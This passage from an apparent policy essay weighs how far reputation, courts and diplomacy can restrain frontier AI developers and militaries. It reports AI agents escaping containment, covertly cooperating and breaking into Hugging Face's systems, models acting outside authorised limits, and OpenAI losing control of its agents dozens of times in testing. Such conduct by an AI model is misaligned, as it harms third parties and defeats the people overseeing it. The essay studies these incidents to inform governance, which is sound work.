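Nolan attributes the steps to pause training partly to the same growing alarm that led to the staff appeal. This is some of the best evidence that social pressure interrupted frontier work. But the companies also needed to find out why their containment had failed before they could safely run similar tests again. Any pause at OpenAI must have been short or partial, because by 28 August it was training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

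Politicians could embarrass AI companies but could not make them answer questions. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about hacking by its own models, which the company had disclosed in July. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the records he requested or fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised limits. A congressman's letter carries no penalty for an incomplete answer, and Anthropic may have judged that further criticism from Casar would hurt it less than releasing the records.

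California's lawsuit, which alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, came too late to have caused the changes of the summer and early autumn. The court could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, pay damages or change its methods, which critics cannot do, but it has not yet ruled. Still, OpenAI's lawyers would have known since July that breaking into another company's computers could lead to a lawsuit, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of shame from the effect of possible enforcement.

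The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contained and tested their models. It can fine each company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), so a maximum fine based on its full-year revenue would exceed $1 billion. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law. If they are right, the Commission can do little more than embarrass the companies over these incidents.

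Public findings about the attack may have made it easier for California to bring its case, but a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to publish less next time. Public blame also did not fall mainly on the company responsible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed the November statement against Anthropic, although OpenAI's agents had broken into his company.

### Recruits, customers and investors

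Miller's argument depends on companies losing people and money, and there is little evidence of either. The companies do not regularly publish how many candidates turn them down or how many employees leave over safety. Matt Clifford, who had written the British government's plan for AI, took a full-time job at Anthropic and, in the week Coxon resigned, announced that he was stepping down as chair of a public research agency. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that members of Parliament had criticised the possible conflict of interest. Clifford kept the job at Anthropic, but one recruit's decision doesn't show whether others stayed away.

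Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying over $100,000 a year at the end of September, according to 凤凰网. That was only three weeks after Coxon's post, and large companies rarely change suppliers so fast. A count from mid-2027 would be more informative, especially alongside customers' reasons for leaving.

Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic first planned to sell, and the company set the price at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. They had two months to consider Coxon's warning, so it evidently did not deter many of them. The share price is weaker evidence about the effect of the November statement, because the shares had never traded on an exchange before the signers published it, so nobody can compare the price before and after. The same comparison is impossible for OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares when its agents broke into Hugging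 Face.

Public hostility has hurt the industry most visibly by obstructing data centres. In polls that Lichtenberg cites, 64 percent of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, 77 percent worried about rising electricity rates, and at least 71 percent opposed having a data centre in their area. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Miller predicted this kind of obstruction, but the objectors were often worried about their electricity bills, not reckless AI research. They also had help from officials who could refuse permission, so developers could not simply ignore them. Careful developers need data centres as much as careless ones do, and a protest against a new building gives neither a reason to test their models longer.

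## Do states restrain their AI programmes for the sake of their standing?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the promise, but neither offered inspections or accepted a penalty for breaking it. A government that broke it would risk only its standing with other governments and its own citizens, and only if they found out. Governments have also made broader promises about military AI without inspections or penalties.

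### Human control over nuclear weapons

The Lima promise changed little for the United States, which had stated in 2022 that a human would always take part in decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France had said much the same, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to follow, so Xi's agreement was the new part. Russia has not made a matching promise. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, built to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders, though people apparently still have a role in it.

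There is no public evidence that either government gave up a plan because of the promise. Few leaders would want a computer to take such a decision away from them, so this is the kind of easy agreement that Downs and colleagues warned about. The promise also allows both countries to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack, and a president with ten minutes to decide might do little more than approve what the software recommends. The promise could become more useful if one side began to fear that an attack would leave no time for a human response, because officials who opposed automating the launch could then quote their own leader.

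### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that provision before other governments joined.

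American forces already had rules on most of what the declaration covers. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it did not require a person to approve each shot. The declaration may have led smaller countries to write such rules for the first time, but the United States gave up very little. Six months after the declaration was launched, the Pentagon announced a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years.

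A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in the same month. Each summit produced a non-binding text on matters such as testing, training and human responsibility for the use of force.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
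| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of the three. The table looks like a Granovetter cascade in reverse, with states dropping out as others do, although the change of American president in 2025 may explain the last row better than China's absence does. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones bound by them.

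Support held up better at the United Nations. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The vote was 152 to 4, with Russia and India against and China abstaining. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and a second one a year later added consultations in New York. More than 150 states backed another resolution in late 2025, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it. None of these votes stopped anyone from building or using such weapons.

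Conduct in war has mostly moved the other way. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can follow a target by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The American military said that humans made the final decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is consistent with the declared norm, but commanders also have a practical reason to check a machine's choice of target, because a mistaken strike can kill their own soldiers.

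### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026 and urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States then announced AI talks between the two governments and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

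The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, counting an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

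Voice of America found that the written statements released after the talks between Trump and Xi contain no agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. Almost any weapon could meet a requirement that humans be "involved", since the word covers both an officer who approves each strike and one who loads a list of targets into a drone and then leaves.

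The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima promise, since armies make many more decisions about ordinary weapons than about nuclear ones. But it is much harder to hold anyone to it. If an American or Chinese drone kills people without an officer's approval, critics will have only Bessent's summary of a private conversation to quote, and neither president has to accept his wording. The incident channel might do more good, because it doesn't depend on shame and officials could use it to explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack.

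### The Paris Call, the red lines and the United Nations

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists four civil society groups and ten companies that joined them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The call remains open to others. The signers declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

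Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised ways to shut their systems down, outside testing "where appropriate", and warnings to one another about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the call lacked effective means of enforcement.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian, but the six governments that signed have little direct control over the companies that build the most capable models. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the critical states are missing. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so the call may influence frontier development more through companies than through governments. However, both companies had already promised more specific testing elsewhere.

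CeSIA had helped organise a more demanding appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and types of AI, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included letting AI command nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance and building systems that copy themselves without permission. Two days later, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

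Governments had announced no such agreement by early December 2026. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on them to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments.

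### Why the Pentagon punished Anthropic

The American government has also acted against a company that insisted on limiting how its AI could be used. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest account is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based largely on undisputed facts and the two sides' emails.

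In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

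Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

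Trump announced the punishment more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the armed forces. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began to remove Claude within days. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the Pentagon official who had written the case against the company sent Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here".

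The government mainly argues that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. A company whose product becomes essential in a war could otherwise hold up an operation it disliked. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

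Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could simply have bought a different model. It sued under two laws, which took it to two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law on sabotage by "an adversary" | 2018 law on sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Danger from Anthropic | No greater than from any other AI model whose workings are opaque | Restrictions trained into Claude had already blocked government tasks |
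| Why the government acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on Anthropic's limited control over the models it supplies to the Pentagon. Once the Pentagon has a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version first. Health officials had found in 2025 that Claude refused some of their requests, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. Lin also saw a contradiction in threatening to treat the company as both indispensable and dangerous. After making those threats,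 the government worked with Anthropic on its powerful new model, Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The majority in Washington gave more weight to uncertainty about how Claude would behave. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to follow the company's own principles, and that the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

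The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, because showing that "any person" might manipulate a product is easier than showing that an American company is an adversary. But the judges also read the same events differently. Lin noted that the worry about opaque models applies to every supplier, so it does not explain why only Anthropic received the label. Katsas could answer that only Anthropic had refused the contract term.

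On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. CCIA, a technology industry association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

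The government used its coercive power against Anthropic while the company was keeping to a limit many people would call responsible, so a developer that adopts such a limit has to fear government coercion as well as lost sales. The wider ban put far more at risk than the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic survived and went on to sell shares at a record scale, but a smaller company might have given in.

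Retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, but there is no sign that their disapproval moved the Pentagon. Lin's ruling came from a court with the power to set aside the government's decision, and officials sought access to Mythos because it was useful.

Nine months after the ultimatum, Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as a diplomatic success. This resembles one of the two limits for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic. The government's position may still be consistent, since it objected to a supplier setting the limit and never said that it wanted weapons without human control. But the Pentagon was apparently more willing to state the norm than to be held to it, since Anthropic could have sued over a broken contract and nobody can sue over an unwritten understanding with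 Xi.

### Do declarations weaken one another?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, thinks governments have already issued too many statements of this kind. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he compares them to money. If a central bank prints more money while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, if governments keep issuing declarations without any more power to enforce them, each new one has less influence on what people expect and do.

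He calls this a "crying wolf" effect, although in his version the danger is real each time, and people learn that nobody will act on the warning. When every summit is called historic, people stop taking the word seriously. Companies and states keep signing, because signing places no burden on them and refusing looks bad, and then change very little. Meanwhile, the public may believe that somebody is dealing with the problem and push less for real rules, so on this view a weak declaration can be worse than none.

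Floridi does not object to all soft law, meaning norms that bind nobody legally. "Iterative" soft law prepares the way for binding rules, while "substitutive" soft law takes their place. He gives four signs for telling them apart while diplomats are still drafting:

- a date on which the text expires or comes up for review
- a stated plan to replace it with binding rules by a certain time
- specific duties for identifiable actors
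- some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of the four is almost certainly substitutive, though one with all four can still fail if governments lose interest. Floridi finds none in the declaration that 88 countries and international organisations adopted in New Delhi in 2026. He also classes the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris (February 2025) summits as substitutive. Only the OECD's AI principles arguably pass, because the organisation's members, mostly rich countries, already review one another's policies and the EU's lawmakers drew on the principles.

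The Lima promise and the Shenzhen understanding have none of the four signs either. The Paris Call of November 2026 does a little better because its companies accepted some duties. The UN resolutions on autonomous weapons look more iterative, since they called for a report from the Secretary-General and a series of meetings for states. Guterres has urged governments since 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026.

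Defenders of non-binding declarations can point to some that prepared the way for binding law. Decades of non-binding principles on data protection preceded the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Nuclear arrangements were fragmented after 1945, but governments created an inspection agency in 1957 and agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, followed years of voluntary principles, though it excludes national defence. At the AI safety summit in Seoul, companies promised safety frameworks of the kind that later helped to shape binding laws.

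Floridi accepts the European examples but doubts that they apply to the states that lead in AI. The EU could legislate for its own market, but no comparable authority exists among those states. He also argues that AI changes within months, so diplomats have far less time than they had with nuclear weapons. He says his argument would be refuted if successive declarations made a binding agreement more likely.

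So far the evidence is mixed. The fall in signatures between Seoul and A Coruña fits Floridi's theory, but another, simpler explanation is that the Trump administration dislikes such texts and some of its allies followed its lead. Support for the UN resolutions did not collapse as they multiplied, which counts slightly against the theory. The Red Lines campaign's deadline may be a better test. If both that deadline and Guterres's, a year later, pass without an agreement, governments will have good reason to discount the next one. An example of a government dropping a planned law because it had signed a declaration would support the theory more directly, but Floridi does not give one.

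### Audiences in Washington and Beijing

An American president has to think about elections, Congress, courts, allies and a press that publishes leaks. Xi faces no competitive election, so the argument that voters punish a government for broken promises hardly applies to him. But he depends on the Communist Party's leadership, and his government has worked hard to look responsible to developing countries. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025 and usually says the UN should take the lead.

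China's record suggests that it would rather weaken a norm than openly reject it. It abstained on the first autonomous weapons resolution, while Russia voted against it. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that the definition excluded any system a human could switch off. This lets China speak in favour of a ban at the UN while its army builds the weapons it wants.

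The Trump administration has been more willing to reject norms openly, at least when they come from international bodies or companies. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum containing the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Adler-Nissen describes states that take pride in a stigma, and an official who writes this similarly expects his own audience to admire him for ignoring critics of military AI. Condemnation from European governments might even help him at home.

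The two leaders share one audience, each other. Neither wants to look weak or slow beside his rival, which pushes them towards building faster. But both also seem to have wanted something to announce after their meetings, and human control is easy to announce because almost nobody opposes it. A summit gives them a reason to state a norm in public but much less reason to keep to it afterwards, as Obama and Xi's pledge on commercial hacking suggests.

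### Can anyone shame a state over secret work?

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two written limits once the model was on classified systems. If the company that built the model could not tell whether its customer was keeping to the terms, foreign diplomats have little chance of doing so. The Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme shows how long a government can break a promise when outsiders cannot check compliance. Hiding software is easier still, because an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside.

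Human control is also hard to judge after a secret becomes public. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target independently. Both sides could say that a human had made the decision, so the dispute was about whether 20 seconds of review amounts to control.

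Shame can still reach a secret programme through the people who work on it and the companies that supply it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers, though the unit could look for another supplier. This pressure works best where journalists can publish and employees can speak without going to prison. The Anthropic lawsuits put private emails and internal Pentagon memoranda on the public record within months, and nothing comparable is likely in China. The pressure will therefore fall more heavily on the United States, and American officials can use that imbalance to argue against accepting any limits.

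## Which norms on frontier AI could hold, and which could not?

No scientist is known to have broken the pause on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, although no law required anyone to observe it. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine on the very day the UN endorsed a norm against such attacks. Six features help to explain why some norms last without enforcement and others don't:

- **A clear line.** People can tell whether an act breaks the norm without a long argument.
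- **Visible violations.** Outsiders find out while their reaction can still hurt.
- **A known culprit.** They can say who did it and be believed.
- **A small gain.** Breaking the norm brings little profit, security or fame.
- **Few potential spoilers.** Only a handful of actors could undo the norm by defecting, so the others can watch each of them.
- **An audience that matters.** The actor depends on people who would condemn it.

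These features roughly match the condition under which a developer's good reputation is worth more to it than what it would gain by breaking the norm. Others are more likely to notice a violation when the rule is clear, violations are visible and the violator can be identified. The developer then loses more reputation if the people who notice are ones whose opinion matters to it.

### How the historical norms score

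| Norm | Clear line | Visible | Known culprit | Small gain | Few spoilers | Audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not using nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in every war | Yes | Voters and allies | Held since 1945 |
| Not using poison gas | Yes | Usually | Often denied | Varies | No | Weak for Iraq and Syria | Held for most states |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | Yes | Mostly | Usually | For most members | No | Strong for most members | Held, but several of Russia's neighbours left |
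| Ban on biological weapons | Partly | No | No | No | No | Strong but uninformed | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| UN norm on critical infrastructure | No | Sometimes | Slowly | No | No | Weak for Russia | Little sign of restraint |
| US–China pledge on commercial hacking | No | Partly | Slowly | No | Partly | Strong in 2015 | Faded within about three years |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | No | Only with statistics | Yes | No | No | Weak | Emissions fell no faster |
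| INPO's grading of nuclear plants | Yes | To other utilities | Yes | Partly | No | Other utilities | Safety improved greatly |
| Pause on recombinant DNA | Yes | On publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Colleagues and funders | Held for seven months |
| No gene-edited babies | Yes | Too late | Yes | No | No | Colleagues | Broken in 2018 |

These scores are rough judgements, and ten cases are too few to show statistically which feature matters most. But stigma seems to work only when violations are visible and the audience is strong. Almost everyone abhorred biological weapons, but this did not restrain the Soviet programme while it stayed secret. Russia's attacks on Ukraine became public, but the governments that condemned them had little left to withhold from Russia.

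Norms also seem more likely to hold when they draw a clear line. Morrow finds in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) that states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons in the twentieth century, while limits on targeting civilians generally failed. There is little room to dispute whether a shell contains gas, but a general can call almost any railway or power station a military target.

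Some cases fit the pattern less well. American presidents had a good deal to gain from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam but did not use them. They also feared a wider war and doubted that the weapons would work, so the norm was not the only restraint. Any army can lay mines, yet most members of the mine ban treaty have kept to it, and the ban does some good even without universal support. INPO got results while hiding its grades from the public, but fellow executives could read them, and a regulator and an insurer backed it. He Jiankui depended on colleagues who condemned gene-edited babies, but he expected them to admire him once he had succeeded.

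Frontier AI has few potential spoilers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count between five and ten American companies at the frontier, and a few more work in China and Europe. That is few enough to watch closely, but a single company could undo some of the proposed norms. How the companies score on the other features depends heavily on what the norm requires.

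### Publishing tests and admitting evaluators

A norm that developers publish their safety test results when they release a model has most of the six features. A missing report is obvious on the day of release, and so is which company failed to publish it. Publishing also takes little time compared with training the model. But the norm is still new. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found in June 2025 that the industry had not yet settled on norms of transparency, and xAI and Google both released models that year before publishing a safety report.

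The most likely way to break this norm unnoticed is to publish only flattering results. A developer could run a test in several ways and report only the version that made the model look safest, or test the model without the tools that customers will give it. It could also keep its most dangerous model for its own researchers, and no report would be due because the model was never released. Reputation alone could probably get reports published, since criticism has already led developers to publish some overdue ones, but it could not guarantee that the reports were complete.

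Outside evaluators can check for that kind of selection if they can see the unpublished results. A company gives up more by admitting them than by publishing a report, because it no longer controls everything that outsiders learn. Legislators' experience suggests that companies see it this way too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drafts of both the California and New York laws required outside evaluation. Both lost the requirement before they became law, in New York's case after fierce opposition.

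A company could admit evaluators and still break this norm. It might show them the model it plans to sell while running a stronger one internally, or give them a week for work that needs two months. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also soften their findings. But an evaluator can resign publicly, as an auditor can, and customers would recognize the resignation as a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let evaluators in without a law requiring it, so reputation can persuade companies to admit them. It is less likely to stop a company from expelling them after a damaging report, unless other developers also admit evaluators and the company would be alone in refusing.

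### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A government would gain little from breaking this norm in ordinary times. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so few governments could break it. What counts as a violation is fairly clear if the norm covers only the final order to launch, but not if it also covers the advice that leads to the order.

The most likely unnoticed breach is therefore a gradual one. Officials could keep a human in the room but shorten the time for a decision and make the software's advice harder to question, until approval became a formality. A government could also build a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet launch system. The system would deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it, so the government would have some reason to reveal it. But the government might prefer to keep it secret as a backup, and outsiders could not detect it in the software.

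Reputation could support the public promise, mainly because most leaders already want to do what it requires. But reputation could not sustain a rule about how much a president relies on a machine's advice. Condemnation after a mistaken launch would also be of little use, so this norm depends more on conviction and fear of accidents than on fear of disgrace.

### Pausing at a danger threshold

Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A norm might require the developer to stop until it has reliable safeguards. This norm would be hard to apply, partly because the developer writes the test, chooses the threshold and interprets the result, and careful experts may disagree about all three.

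A threshold based on computing power would be easier to measure. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models above this figure to be especially dangerous. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below the line, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. It did so partly by using more computing power on each answer, which the threshold did not count. A norm based on this figure would be clear but would draw the line in the wrong place. Naming the dangerous abilities directly would fix that, but it would be harder to tell which models the norm covered.

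The best evidence that a developer might observe such a norm is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public. Mythos could find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. CSIS regards this as consistent with the company's promise at Seoul to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, but stresses that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another company might have chosen differently. Two months later, the government used export controls to bar anyone who was not an American citizen from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, but the order did not restrict whether Anthropic could build them.

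Withholding a model from the public is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. Anthropic could still sell Mythos to the organisations it chose, learn from it and work on its successor. A developer that wanted to break the norm unnoticed would do much the same, announcing a delay while it continued to train the model and use it internally. It could also decide that the test was inconclusive. Reputation alone might sometimes delay a public release, particularly when the danger is easy to explain, as it was with hacking. It is very unlikely to stop training, because outsiders see little of it and a rival may be weeks behind.

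### Not building superintelligence

A norm against building superintelligence scores badly on almost every feature. There is no agreed point at which superintelligence begins, and a company could approach it through a series of ordinary products, each slightly better than the last. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a related problem for legislators. Suppose a regulated model discovers a more efficient way to build AI, and the developer uses it to train a second model that falls below the regulatory threshold. It is unclear whether the rule should cover the second model, or a third built with the second's help. A ban on superintelligence would raise the same questions.

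A company that expects the winner to dominate the industry may see an almost unlimited gain in breaking the norm, and one defector would be enough to undo it. The people who would judge that company are also divided. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted to wait for proof of safety, but investors bought shares in a company that told them it planned to have AI systems improve their successors.

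Reputation alone could not sustain a norm against pursuing superintelligence. No such norm currently exists among leading developers, who pursue it openly. If one did, a developer could break it unnoticed by calling its work something else, such as automated research or a better coding assistant. Public disgust might still help by making a treaty or a law easier to pass. A cap on the size of data centres or training runs would give inspectors something to measure, but that would be enforcement, and the inspectors would have to keep adjusting the cap as methods improved.

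### More force without a new regulator

A norm can gain force from existing institutions. Each begins by making a bad reputation more damaging, and at some point a legal penalty takes over.

| Source of pressure | Social sanction | Enforcement begins when |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Critics and customers cite a voluntary standard | A court orders damages or a change of conduct |
| Insurers | They charge more or refuse cover | The law forbids a developer to operate without insurance |
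| Buyers | They choose a more careful supplier | A court enforces a contract, or a government forbids others to buy |
| Whistleblowers | Employees tell colleagues or the press | An authority acts on a report or punishes retaliation |
| Rankings | A bad grade embarrasses a developer | The law attaches a penalty to the grade |

Courts can give voluntary standards legal force through negligence law, under which a company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the resulting harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already have this force in the United States, since a judge or jury can use them to decide what care was reasonable. They rely partly on a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up weather warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but the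 court held the owner responsible because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

The same reasoning could apply to safety tests. Suppose a round of tests costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The tests would prevent an expected loss of $200 million, so a court could find a developer careless for skipping them, even if every other developer skipped them too.

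Kierans and colleagues apply this to pausing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan would be liable for damage that followed from not having one, and that many developers already seem to be in breach. This goes further than the older cases can support. A voluntary standard is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive, and a victim would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm. Having a plan also doesn't oblige a developer to carry it out.

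A developer can't escape negligence law by promising less, because the court asks what a careful company would have done. Laws against misleading the public, by contrast, affect only companies that have said something. The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also lists deceptive safety claims among the accusations. The court has not ruled on them, but a win for California would give developers another reason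 to promise less.

Insurers have helped to police nuclear plants. Research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they obey the regulations. An AI insurer could similarly require outside tests or better protection of model weights before covering a developer. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain policies. An exclusion puts little pressure on a developer that can operate uninsured, although its business customers may refuse to take on the risk themselves.

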